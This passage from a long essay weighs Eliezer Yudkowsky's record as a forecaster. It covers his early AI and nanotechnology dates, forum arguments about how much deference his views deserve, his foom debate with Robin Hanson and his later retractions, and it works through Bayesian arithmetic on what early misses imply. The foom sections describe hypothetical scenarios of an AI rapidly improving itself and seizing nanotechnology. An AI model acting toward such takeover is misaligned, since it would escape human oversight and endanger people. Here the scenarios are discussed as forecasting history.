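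Giving Yudkowsky credit for the ideas also requires deciding which of them were his. Gwern described Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* as Yudkowsky's work with an Oxford logo added. Another commenter then found a message that Bostrom had sent Yudkowsky on the Extropians list on 6 December 1998. Yudkowsky had been arguing that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom answered that an AI could be highly intelligent without wanting to act morally. This is an early version of what is now called the orthogonality thesis, a central part of the case that AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky took at least another year or two to accept it. He also influenced Bostrom, since a chapter of *Superintelligence* uses terms and arguments from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson.

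Gwern wrote that many people on SL4 had assumed any AI would automatically be friendly, and that the opinions of professional AI researchers in the 1990s were no better. If so, Yudkowsky began with a common mistake and did better than most by correcting it within a few years.

### The price of entry

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Garfinkel's post. He thought that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that many people pay too much attention to his views. But he downvoted the post because he didn't think a mixed track record could show that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than any other smart person who has spent a long time on AI risk. He called that claim "transparently false" on any reasonable reading.

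Ngo's reason was that, unlike someone forecasting the weather, a person who opens up a new field has to make large claims before anybody knows which questions are the right ones, and some of those claims will be badly wrong. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought that if nobody could write a post like Garfinkel's about other researchers, it was almost entirely because they had never made big claims. Many couldn't have, because they hadn't had the early insights themselves.

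Ngo also thought that a few thinkers produce most of the important original ideas, and that people underestimate this because an argument seems obvious once they have heard it. He asked readers to consider how much worse than Yudkowsky they would have been at inventing the arguments for AI risk, and how many dumb things they would have said if they had tried. He thought the effective altruism community's strong movement toward Yudkowsky's views over ten years was better evidence about Yudkowsky than anything in the post.

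Ngo also distinguished between people who report the probability their own reasoning leads to and people who first adjust it towards what everybody else thinks. Suppose a researcher's own analysis gives a 60% chance of disaster, but she reports 15% because her colleagues are at 10%. She will look more careful than a colleague who reports his 60% unadjusted, though the two have reasoned in the same way. If readers then defer to her, they are partly deferring to the people she deferred to, and independent views gradually disappear. Ngo thought Yudkowsky might look less calibrated than other people partly because he always gives his own view.

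Garfinkel replied that Ngo had confused whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker with whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He agreed with the first, but argued that hardly anyone in their community still doubted that AI risk was worth taking seriously, and that the important question now was how large the risk is.

I don't think calling bad misses "the price of entry" for original thinking answers the objection. It explains why an original thinker will have some, but explaining his errors doesn't make his next estimate more accurate. It does give people a reason to read him closely and to take his new ideas seriously when they first sound absurd.

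Ngo answered that Garfinkel's distinction assumes a few well-defined questions, for which people only need the best available numbers. He thought this was rarely the case, that people usually have to work out first which considerations matter, and that an innovative thinker is more useful for this than a well-calibrated one.

### How much the numbers change

Rohin Shah thought this was true for researchers, who need new ideas, but not for people who have to make decisions now. Ngo disagreed. If Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, even for claims he gives 90%, that would be a very bad record for a forecaster. But he argued that estimates of how much good a grant will do are so uncertain that a factor of two should rarely change the decision to fund it. Another commenter objected that a factor of two can matter a lot when every option might do serious harm. In nuclear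 policy, for example, each strategy has critics who think it makes war more likely. Ngo said he hadn't thought much about nuclear policy, but he doubted that altruists working on AI should bother with actions whose expected benefits and harms were that close.

Shah thought the differences were far larger than a factor of two. He gave the example of pandemic prevention, which is worth about 5,000 times as much if the chance of doom from AI is 50% as it is if the chance is 99.99%, the figure attributed to Yudkowsky. Shah's own estimate was below 50%.

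Shah's other examples were rougher. He guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher, while Shah would give them more than 50%. He also asked whether somebody should set up an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could cut the risk by ten percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, and that the rest of the field could cut it by at most 0.01 points. On those figures, Yudkowsky's health would be a thousand times as important as everybody else's work on alignment, whereas Shah thought it was between ten and a hundred times less important.

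Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed anything so extreme, and he proposed a different calculation for the health project. He thought its value depended mainly on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims behind his research. Suppose that Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and Ngo gives them 10%. Somebody who defers entirely to one or the other will value the project nine times as highly in the first case as in the second. But Ngo was recommending something milder. He would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% to correct for overconfidence, and give the result 30% of the weight. If everybody else in the field agrees with Ngo, the other 70% goes to his figure of 10%:

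0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

Someone who gives Yudkowsky no special weight ends up at about 0.1. So the disagreement between Ngo and Garfinkel changes the value of the project by a factor of two, which Ngo called pretty low.

Shah called this a crazy way to work out cost-effectiveness. He compared it to choosing between treating children for parasitic worms and giving cash to poor families. If one person is 70% sure that the supporters of deworming are right and another is 50% sure, Ngo's method makes deworming only 1.4 times as valuable to the first as to the second. That leaves out how much good deworming does if its supporters are right, which might be many times as much as the cash does. Shah added that the method seemed to rule out any action being more than about ten times as good as the one its critics preferred, because the ratio of 90% to 10% is only nine.

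Shah's objection to the arithmetic is sound, but his own examples lose some of their force when a person defers only in part. Suppose that a funder gives 30% of the weight to someone who puts doom at 99.99%, and 70% to people who put it at 50%. The chance that humanity survives AI is then:

0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.35

Work on pandemics keeps 35% of its value, down from 50%. Most of the factor of 5,000 disappears, because a gloomy view given 30% of the weight can remove at most 30% of the value.

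The weight that people give to Yudkowsky can matter a great deal when he expects far more benefit from an action than anyone else does, but it matters less when he thinks an action is pointless. Suppose that on Shah's view the health project would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, and on Yudkowsky's by ten. With 30% of the weight on Yudkowsky, the average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 3.07 points, about thirty times Shah's figure.

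Shah also asked why Ngo hadn't considered giving weight to Yudkowsky's actual views without halving anything. Shah thought he would do that himself if he had no expertise in AI and wanted to defer. But correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence requires knowing roughly how large it is, and an outsider has to learn that mostly from Yudkowsky's track record. On Ngo's numbers, skipping the correction raises the answer from 0.205 to 0.34, which changes it nearly as much as ignoring Yudkowsky altogether. Ngo's method therefore needs the kind of evidence that Garfinkel collected, even though Ngo thought it unfair to use that evidence to dismiss Yudkowsky.

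Ngo's better reply was that a person's estimates depend on one another. A funder who learns that Yudkowsky puts doom at 99.99% might move all her money from pandemics to AI. But Yudkowsky also thinks that very little of the AI safety work money can fund would help, so in his view the new grants may be almost worthless too. She has adopted one of his beliefs and ignored a related one. Ngo concluded that people should defer to a whole worldview, meaning a connected set of beliefs about a subject, rather than to one estimate at a time.

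### Following advice instead of averaging beliefs

Ngo formed part of this position during the argument and set it out properly a month later in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He contrasts two ways of using the views of people who disagree. In what he calls the epistemic approach, you estimate how accurate each person is, average their probabilities weighted by accuracy, and act on the result. He gives Garfinkel as an example of someone who defers in this way. In the policy approach, which Ngo prefers, you first work out what you should do according to each worldview, then combine the recommendations, giving more weight to worldviews whose recommendations have been useful.

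He illustrates the difference with an application to MIT. One adviser thinks you will probably get in but will regret going, and another thinks you will probably be rejected but would love it there. Suppose the first gives you a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy there, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Each then thinks there is a 9% chance that you will get in and be happy. If you average their answers to each question separately, you get 50% for both, and multiplying these gives a 25% chance, which is higher than either adviser believes. Under the policy approach, both tell you not to put much effort into the application, and you take their advice.

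For harder cases, Ngo suggests imagining a parliament where each worldview's representatives get votes in proportion to how much you trust that worldview. They can use their votes on the decisions that matter most to them and give way on the others. If the decision is how to allocate money, you can give each worldview a share of the budget. He thinks this also explains why people should rely mostly on their own worldview, since they understand it best and know how to apply it to their situation.

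Ngo argues that calibration matters much less, because someone with an overconfident worldview will often rank the options in the same order as someone who is well calibrated, and so give nearly the same advice. He cares more about whether someone's predictions were new and in the right direction. A person who rejects every extreme claim will usually be right, but may do great harm the one time such a claim is true.

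Ngo discusses four problems with the policy approach. First, policies can be harder to combine than probabilities, because a person can't go both left and right, though he thinks real life usually allows a compromise. Second, there is less evidence about how well advice has worked than about whether predictions came true. He admits that people may have to judge worldviews mostly by their predictions, but wants them to treat the predictions as a sign of how good the advice is. Third, a worldview should sometimes have more influence over certain people than over others, for instance over those whose skills matter most under that worldview. He would let worldviews trade influence to achieve this. Fourth, the approach is complex, because deciding whom to believe requires a theory of negotiation. He answers that people find compromise intuitive even when they can't write down the rules.

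The policy approach suits a foundation deciding how to divide its budget. It is less useful to the people Garfinkel was largely writing for, who have read Yudkowsky and want to know how likely AI is to kill them, because it deliberately avoids estimating that probability.

It also leaves open how much weight to give each worldview. Shah thought the approach was reasonable, but pointed out that cutting a person's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 still moves a fifth of the money. In his view, Garfinkel's post was evidence about what that weight should be. He and Ngo then scored several signs that people might use to set it. The scores out of ten are rough impressions:

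| What to look at | How easy to judge (Shah) | How well it predicts a person's future impact (Shah) | How well it predicts it (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and probabilities | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| How well past advice would have worked | 1 | 7 | No score, but "not that hard to evaluate" |

The largest disagreement is about coherence. Ngo thought the biggest achievements often require strong, coherent views. Shah replied that most experts are coherent within their own subject, so coherence doesn't help much in choosing between them. He added that plenty of popular science books are coherent and wrong. The plan for Flare, Aicore and Elisson supports Shah, because it was remarkably coherent and almost none of it came true.

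Both men considered past advice a good guide in principle. Ngo argued that poor calibration often doesn't change the advice a person gives. In his example, someone thinks there is a 90% chance of solving nanotechnology within a decade when the right figure is 50%. That person would probably recommend working on nanotechnology, or on making it safe, at either probability.

The example is awkward for Yudkowsky, because his nanotechnology forecast was off by much more than that and did affect his advice. It was his main reason for telling people in 2000 to hurry with AI, and by his own later view, an AI built in that hurry would probably have killed everyone. When Ngo called Yudkowsky's influence robustly good, he was referring to different advice, which was to start technical work on alignment. People started that work much earlier because of Yudkowsky. If he is judged by his advice, his record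 from 2000 therefore looks worse than the missed dates suggest, but his record from the following years looks much better.

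## Whether he corrected the faults behind the forecasts

Yudkowsky has disowned the early forecasts, but he could have done so without changing the habits of thought that led to them. He made three separate mistakes. He got the dates wrong, was far too sure of them, and expected a superintelligence to be good without anyone making it good. He could have corrected the last mistake and still be a poor forecaster, so it matters which mistakes he has admitted and whether he kept making the others.

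### What he took back

Yudkowsky's earliest retraction is the note declaring much of "The Plan to Singularity" obsolete. In it, he changed his strategy but didn't withdraw any dates. When he last edited the page, in April 2001, it still gave 2010 as the target and 2005 as his preferred year. By then he expected one small team to do what he had previously assigned to a whole industry, so he had become more confident.

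He went much further on his personal website, where he tells visitors to treat anything "from 2001 or earlier" as the work of a different person with the same name, and says he doesn't share that person's opinions. He also calls everything up to the end of 2002 obsolete, which is presumably why Garfinkel speaks of work before 2003. Both statements cover the disputed dates, since he had published all of them by 2001. The statements differ only on work from 2002, such as "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which he calls obsolete but hasn't attributed to a different person.

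Neither statement covers "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", if Garfinkel is right to use it as evidence of what Yudkowsky believed in about 2005. Garfinkel quotes Yudkowsky telling recruits in it that the successor to the theory in "Levels of Organization" would save time and might let the project get by with fewer people, as long as they were brilliant. Yudkowsky had accepted by then that a superintelligence could be dangerous, but he still expected an unpublished theory of his own to replace a large team, as he had in 2000.

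A blanket disavowal also doesn't show what he learned, because it covers every opinion he held, good or bad, without a reason for rejecting any of them.

He did give reasons in autobiographical posts from 2007 and 2008. In "My Wild and Reckless Youth" (2007), he described an old theory of his that required neurons to exploit quantum gravity. He had made sure it was testable, as scientists are supposed to, and thought that was good enough, although he had never had much reason to believe the theory. The 2008 posts are more about AI. "Raised in Technophilia" traces his early optimism to a childhood full of enthusiasm for technology. In "My Best and Worst Mistake", he wrote that refusing to define intelligence had left him with a vague idea of what he was trying to build. In "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he described realising that he could have destroyed the world if his plans had worked.

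Garfinkel describes these posts as an account of why Yudkowsky took so long to become afraid of AI, and that description fits the ones from 2008. The post about quantum gravity is a partial exception, because its lesson about believing something on too little evidence applies to forecasts as much as to theories of the brain. But Yudkowsky drew that lesson from a theory of the brain, not from the date he had forecast for nanotechnology.

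In the comments on his own post, Garfinkel said he had hoped to find a passage where Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent years expecting nanotechnology to kill everyone, had been wrong, and had drawn on that experience when forecasting the danger from AI. Garfinkel couldn't find one, but said he might have missed it because Yudkowsky has written so much.

### The debate with Hanson

Within weeks of publishing "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", Yudkowsky had a chance to show what he had learned. In November 2008, he and Robin Hanson began a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias about "foom", the idea that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it far surpassed everyone else. Yudkowsky used the term to mean that the AI would pull far ahead in weeks or hours, and could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology.

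Hanson opened by asking what would convince an investor that an imaginary company had even a tiny chance of taking over the world by using its tools to improve its tools and keeping the results to itself. He then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of a thousand professionals working versions of hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood where computers were going better than almost anyone, but his team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky's plan for Flare and Aicore had also relied on tools that would improve each other, and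 it achieved far less than Engelbart did.

In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky answered that the important difference was how fast a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. Engelbart's tools helped his team a little, but they didn't change their users' brains. An AI that rewrites its own code would be improving the system that makes the improvements. This is a good reason to think AI could behave differently from earlier tools, but it doesn't show that a small team could build such an AI or that the feedback would be strong enough.

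Yudkowsky and Hanson met in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to imagine "a brain in a box in a basement", which became the best-known phrase from the debate, though he had borrowed it from someone else. In this scenario, a team much like the AI projects of the day would find some deep new insights, combine them with published work, and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson thought there was only a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, but said that somebody ought to work on it. He compared the idea to a Bond villain on an island who invents more than the rest of the world put together.

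Yudkowsky's forecast had changed in some ways since 1999, when he imagined an AI waking up at the institute and taking control of the nanotechnology laboratory in the basement. He no longer expected the AI to be good by default, and he had stopped giving a year. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a 2013 report included in the collected debate, he wrote of the timing, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". But he still expected a small team, a few insights and a sudden leap, with nanotechnology coming soon after the AI.

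Yudkowsky also still thought that hardware mattered little. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's reasons were weak. One was that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel was willing to suppose that about ten million lines of code could therefore be enough to produce a human-level AI, but he pointed out that computing power might still be the main obstacle. Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake in 1999, when he inferred that nanotechnology was close because a short message could specify it.

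Yudkowsky also argued from the gap between chimpanzees and people. Their brains are built in much the same way, but chimpanzees do no science, so he concluded that a small improvement in design can bring an enormous gain in ability. He had argued the same way from Neanderthals in "The Plan to Singularity". The comparison with chimpanzees is better, because we can at least observe what chimpanzees do. Hanson instead attributed the gap to language and to the knowledge people have shared and added to for a very long time. On his view, an improved human dropped in a forest without either would still lose to the rest of us.

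### Twenty orders of magnitude

Garfinkel wrote that when Hanson pressed Yudkowsky in their debate, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. That would multiply the world economy by a hundred billion billion.

Yudkowsky was more careful in his own words, which Garfinkel put in a footnote. Hanson had brought up the number, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right", unless Hanson meant the very end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that bringing the AI to a critical point would take some number of years. He then expected an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology, and some more after it.

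So Yudkowsky rejected the figure as a description of the whole process, and Garfinkel's main text makes him sound more extreme than he was. But Yudkowsky accepted that growth might be that fast at the end, and his account already included an improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before nanotechnology. Garfinkel reasonably argued that a prediction of ten orders of magnitude with some delay would still be very extreme. Yudkowsky had never seen anything grow like this, and he was relying on nanotechnology, the subject of his worst forecast, to make it possible.

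### Who did better

Hanson made mistakes too, and his worst was about Cyc. He thought AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and he admired Cyc's hand-typed collection of facts so much that he expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky proposed a test that still seems good, which was to replace all the English words in a program with random strings and see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, because its ability never depended on the names of the pieces. Yudkowsky thought Cyc would be left with a few simple mathematical objects and no knowledge of the real world. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc might not have enough information or might have it in the wrong form, and today's leading AI systems don't use it.

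The most careful scoring of the debate is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, from 2023. To avoid cherry-picking, the reviewer took predictions only from a 2013 book that collects the debate and later material, and counted only claims for which strong evidence had come in. Each point went to the person whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened.

| Point in dispute | Who did better, according to the reviewer |
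|---|---|
| Whether Cyc was a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| Whether AI would come before copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Whether AI systems could easily share what they had learned | Hanson, clearly |
| Whether improvements to one AI would help other projects | Hanson, clearly |
| Whether algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson, clearly |
| Whether AI needs the knowledge people have built up | Too unclear to call, perhaps slightly Hanson |
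| Whether AI needs a few big insights or many small ones | Depends on how one reads the claims |

The reviewer gave Hanson a small advantage overall, but thought a reader who cared a lot about Cyc could call it a draw.

The points about sharing are the most useful for judging how Yudkowsky forecasts. In 2008 every AI project had its own design, and he expected this to prevent projects from sharing what their AIs learned. If two AIs learned about apples separately, he thought, their ideas about apples would effectively be in different languages. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible versions and then settle on a standard one. Hanson was right. Most leading systems now use the same basic kind of neural network, and people can sometimes combine two versions of a network by averaging the numbers inside them. Yudkowsky had assumed that a young field would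 stay as it was. Hanson knew less about AI but made the better prediction because he asked how other technologies had developed.

A commenter on the review cited figures relevant to the disagreement about computing power. Between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match an early image-recognition program by a factor of 44, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Another commenter objected that the factor of 44 came from one narrow measure and didn't represent algorithms in general. Gains from algorithms and hardware also overlap, because researchers invent some algorithms specifically to make use of more hardware. Still, it would be very hard to explain AI progress in those years without the growth in hardware, which Yudkowsky had more or less left out.

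Yudkowsky's defenders also have some evidence. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as a defeat for Hanson's view that the need for accumulated human knowledge would hold AI back. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make fast progress without such knowledge. More general systems have depended on it heavily, since companies train language models on much of what people have written. The reviewer thought the claims were too vague for either man to declare victory.

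Yudkowsky believes that events since the debate have supported his side more than Hanson's. He has said that Hanson didn't expect anything like GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do many different tasks, and that he himself had pointed out to Hanson that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex" in their brains. The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. He may have made it elsewhere, but it's hard to give him credit for a prediction without a source.

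Other people's opinions of the debate are easy to misremember too. Defending Yudkowsky in 2022, Oliver Habryka first wrote that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had found Hanson's predictions particularly bad. He later corrected this. Christiano thought Hanson had come off better on whether progress would be sudden and whether one project would leave its competitors behind.

### Giving up dates

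The best evidence that Yudkowsky corrected at least one of these faults is a dialogue he published on 1 December 2021, six months before Garfinkel's post. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Eliezer argues with several people who have tried to date human-level AI by comparing computers with biology. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second. In the dialogue, Moravec says that supercomputers will match this by about 2010, so strong AI should arrive around then. He adds that a tenfold error would move the date by only a few years.

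Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power an AI needs at a given level of knowledge. People can graph the first but have no good way of graphing the other two, so a date based on the first alone is worthless.

Moravec allows for a tenfold error in the computing power needed, but if nobody knows how to write the program, the estimate could easily be off by a factor of a million. If computing power doubles every two years, an error that large shifts the forecast date by forty years. The computing power needed also falls as people learn more, at an unknown rate.

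Yudkowsky compares predicting AI's arrival from computing power to predicting it from electricity use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when people can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparisons of computing power look more sensible only because people know less about how brains and future AIs use it. He makes the same objection to a 2020 report from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which estimated the cost of training a neural network the size of a brain and got a median date of 2050.

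This rejects the method behind his own date of 2021, and he comes close to saying so. When a character in the dialogue tries another comparison with biology, Eliezer tells him that the trick had failed for Moravec and "didn't work when a certain teenager tried it". But he never mentions that the teenager's calculation had pointed to 2021, even though he published the dialogue in December of that year. The only forecast of his own that he quotes is the 1999 one about seed AI and nanotechnological war.

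Yudkowsky seems to have needed some prompting to do even this much. He says that Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the institute, read a draft and thought the old predictions should be acknowledged somehow. Yudkowsky agreed this was fair but said he disliked arguing from his own mistakes, because he thought people who get something wrong when they are young too often go on to assume that nobody else could have done better.

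He is also harder on himself than some of his defenders are. He writes that he would like to call himself a random reckless teenager, but that by 1999 people were already inviting him to online discussions of the Singularity and mentioning him in books, so he had been wrong "in the capacity of a minor public intellectual". But he doesn't think his younger self was completely foolish about AI. He argues that, for all anyone knew in 1999, enough effort might have produced it by 2005, and that the right answer to when it would arrive was "I don't know".

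Anyone who accepts that answer must give up the early dates and the confidence that went with them. So Garfinkel was wrong if he meant that Yudkowsky had only ever admitted to neglecting alignment. Habryka replied by citing the dialogue, though he granted that the reference was somewhat obscure. But Yudkowsky admits much less about nanotechnology. He quotes his prediction of a war before 2015, then defends his younger self "at least about AI timelines". He never explains why he expected nanotechnology so soon, though that mistake had made everything else seem urgent.

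In the dialogue, Yudkowsky says that he tries to move his dates for AI a little later because "actual Time seems to run slower than my attempts to eyeball it". This is closer to what Garfinkel was looking for, because it is a correction based on Yudkowsky's own record and he applies it to his current forecasts. He doesn't say how large the correction is.

Yudkowsky now refuses to name a year. He says that naming years harms clear thinking, and he worries that any number he put into words would be worse than his intuition. He admits that his behaviour implies a median well before 2050. This restraint is a real change from the confident dates of 1999 and 2001, and it follows from his view that nobody can time AI until it is very near. But it also prevents anyone else from checking whether his sense of timing has improved. Some readers of Garfinkel's post thought his refusal showed contempt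 for forecasting in general.

Yudkowsky has an answer to people who say he should at least move towards everyone else's dates. In a dialogue he wrote, a character called Humbali argues that anyone who might be wrong should spread out their probabilities, which pushes the expected date further away. The character Eliezer asks him about a forecaster whose probabilities are extremely spread out, with a median 50,000 years from now. That forecaster is about 99% sure that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years, and Humbali has to admit that this sounds overconfident. So being less sure of an early date doesn't automatically mean expecting a later one. The argument is sound, but it doesn't help someone whose past dates have all been too early, because that record is a specific reason to expect later dates, as Yudkowsky himself seems to accept.

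### What he still argues

Yudkowsky repeats several of his old arguments in the dialogue. He again compares the brain to a spreadsheet running on a huge number of slow processors, as he did in his 2001 reply to Jim Fehlinger. He also imagines a textbook from the future that would explain how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, which recalls his 100K of information about nanotechnology.

But he no longer draws dates from these arguments. In 2001 the slowness of neurons helped convince him that AI was only a few years away. In 2021 he used it to show that human-level AI could need less computing than a brain, and he said plainly that nobody can tell from this when to expect it.

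He also still underrated what computing power would do. He wrote that he mostly suspected that the design behind GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a human brain and trained in the same way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Language models have since gone much further than that. Companies changed the design and the training along the way, so nobody has run exactly the experiment he described, but a reader who took his suspicion seriously would have had a very surprising few years. He also doubted that "mixture of experts", a way of dividing a network into parts and using only some of them at a time, would go anywhere. It is now common in the largest models. (He said that he wouldn't have drawn attention to the technique if he had thought it promising, because he didn't want to speed AI up.)

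In the same dialogue he regretted part of his debate with Hanson. He had argued that AI could achieve at least a certain amount with simple methods, and he thought he should have stressed that this was a lower limit. He wrote that he seemed to have forgotten this himself, judging by how he felt when AlphaGo and GPT-3 appeared. He was admitting an error about how well AI would generalise, but not about how much hardware it would need. In a later discussion with Richard Ngo, he accepted that recent results had come from people spending huge amounts on computing, but he attributed this to the researchers' limitations and thought better researchers could have managed with less.

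*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats Yudkowsky's explanation as explaining away the evidence. The explanation could be true, since people needing enormous computers doesn't prove that nobody could have done without them. But he was supposed to be predicting what real researchers would do. The reviewer also noticed that he now wants international limits on large clusters of AI chips, which would make little sense if computing power were unimportant. So he seems to accept now that computing power matters in practice, while still believing that a clever enough programmer wouldn't need it.

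### Objections to the dialogue

The comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* include some serious criticism. Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, argued that computing power deserves the most attention in any forecast of AI because it has changed the most. It has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI and its software has grown by only a few. He thought that hardware growth explained more of the progress in AI than workforce growth did. If he was right, a forecaster who can measure only one of the causes of progress is much better off measuring hardware.

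Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, doubted that hardware could make up for bad algorithms. She asked whether anyone believed that a 1960s-style chatbot could compete with GPT-3 if it had enough computing power.

Christiano answered with figures from chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. On modern hardware, the 1995 winner could have won for far less than a thousandth of what the computing cost at the time. By this measure, hardware had improved much more than software. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs hardly improve no matter how much computing power they get. So Shulman was right that hardware drives a lot of progress, but extra hardware can also be useless to people who don't know what to do with it, as Yudkowsky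 had said.

Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. In his 1988 book, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to be powerful enough by 2030. Christiano took this to mean that AI would have major effects sometime between those dates. Another commenter found the words "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. If that was Moravec's forecast, it hasn't failed yet, and in 2026 it doesn't look foolish. Yudkowsky suggested in the thread that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after ten more years had passed.

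This matters because Moravec is the main example of failure in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". Yudkowsky may still be right that the method is unsound, since a bad argument can produce an accurate date by luck. But "never" was a strong word when one of the most famous forecasts made this way could still come true. He had become much more careful about predicting when AI would arrive, but he was as sure as ever that other people's methods for predicting it were wrong.

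### Compared with AI today

The leading AI systems in 2026 come from large companies that spend enormous sums on computing. Several of these companies are close behind one another, and they learn from each other's published work and products. This fits Hanson's picture of an industry improving together much better than Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with a secret insight building a brain in a box in a basement.

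The feedback that Yudkowsky expected has become more plausible, though. Laboratories now report that their AI systems do a growing share of the research for the next ones. This is close to the idea behind seed AI, although these systems learned from data and run in giant data centres. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found the feedback "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. In the arithmetic Yudkowsky gave Horgan, k is still below 1, so each improvement leads to a smaller one.

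That finding is consistent with both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's, so it neither refutes nor confirms the sudden leap. Yudkowsky always expected the process to look unimpressive until it passed a critical point. Hanson also expected AI to speed up economic growth enormously, but through the whole economy at once, and he too would have predicted a gradual rise in AI's share of research.

Hardware could slow a leap or speed it up. If progress depends on computing power, an AI trying to improve itself may have to wait for people to build more chips and power stations, which would slow it down and make it easier to notice. But an AI that starts out in a large data centre already has a lot of computing power, and might find ways to use it better. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky considered an AI that a large organisation had built on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning.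 He wrote that this case was hard for him to analyse because he expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms, but that he couldn't call it implausible.

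## How much an early miss says about later judgment

The forecasts Yudkowsky made at about twenty count against his judgment now only if people who are still poor forecasters are more likely to have such misses in their past than people who have become good ones. If both groups have them equally often, a reader can't use the misses to tell which group Yudkowsky belongs to, however bad they were.

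### Putting numbers on it

Suppose a reader has no idea whether Yudkowsky is still overconfident, so she starts at 50%. She thinks about people who were twenty in a circle like the Extropians. She guesses that 90% of those who stay overconfident would have made forecasts like his. Among those who later reform she guesses 60%, since bold dates were common in that circle. The numbers are invented, but the method is the standard one for weighing evidence. She divides one by the other to get the likelihood ratio:

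0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5

Then she multiplies her starting odds by it. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, so her suspicion rises from 50% to 60%.

The effect on what she believes about AI is smaller still. Suppose a good forecaster's 90% claims come true 90% of the time and an overconfident one's only 60% of the time. If Yudkowsky gives some claim 90%, she should give it this much before and after learning about the misses:

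0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72

The misses cost him three percentage points. She had already taken off fifteen because she didn't know how reliable he was.

The ratio depends heavily on how common such forecasts were in the circle. If nearly everyone made them, say 98% of the people who stayed overconfident and 95% of those who reformed, the ratio is 1.03 and her suspicion only reaches 51%. If they were rare, at 30% and 5%, the ratio is 6 and her suspicion reaches 86%. Oliver Habryka was in effect arguing for a ratio near 1 when he said he could find crazier teenage opinions for every leading effective altruist.

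A similar miss at thirty would matter more, because most people who are going to reform have done so by then. Suppose 60% of the people who stay overconfident make another bad miss at about that age, compared with 20% of the reformed. The ratio for the second miss is then 3, and the two misses together give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, or a suspicion of 82%. If he makes no bad miss at that age, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and her suspicion falls to 43%. That is lower than where she started, so a good record at thirty would more than cancel the miss at twenty.

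Yudkowsky was twenty-nine when he debated Hanson in 2008. A reader who counts his views on small teams and hardware as a second bad miss will end up closer to 82%. The figure should be somewhat lower, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two misses are independent. Yudkowsky had held his view on small teams since 2000, so the two misses were partly one long-held mistake.

### When a critic goes looking for misses

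These sums also assume that the reader chose the forecast before she knew how it turned out. As the example with forty forecasts showed, a miss that a critic has searched for proves much less. If Yudkowsky made five equally bold and independent forecasts at twenty, and the critic reports one that failed, the same percentages give a ratio of only:

(1 − 0.1⁵) / (1 − 0.4⁵) = 1.01

Her suspicion then moves from 50% to 50.3%.

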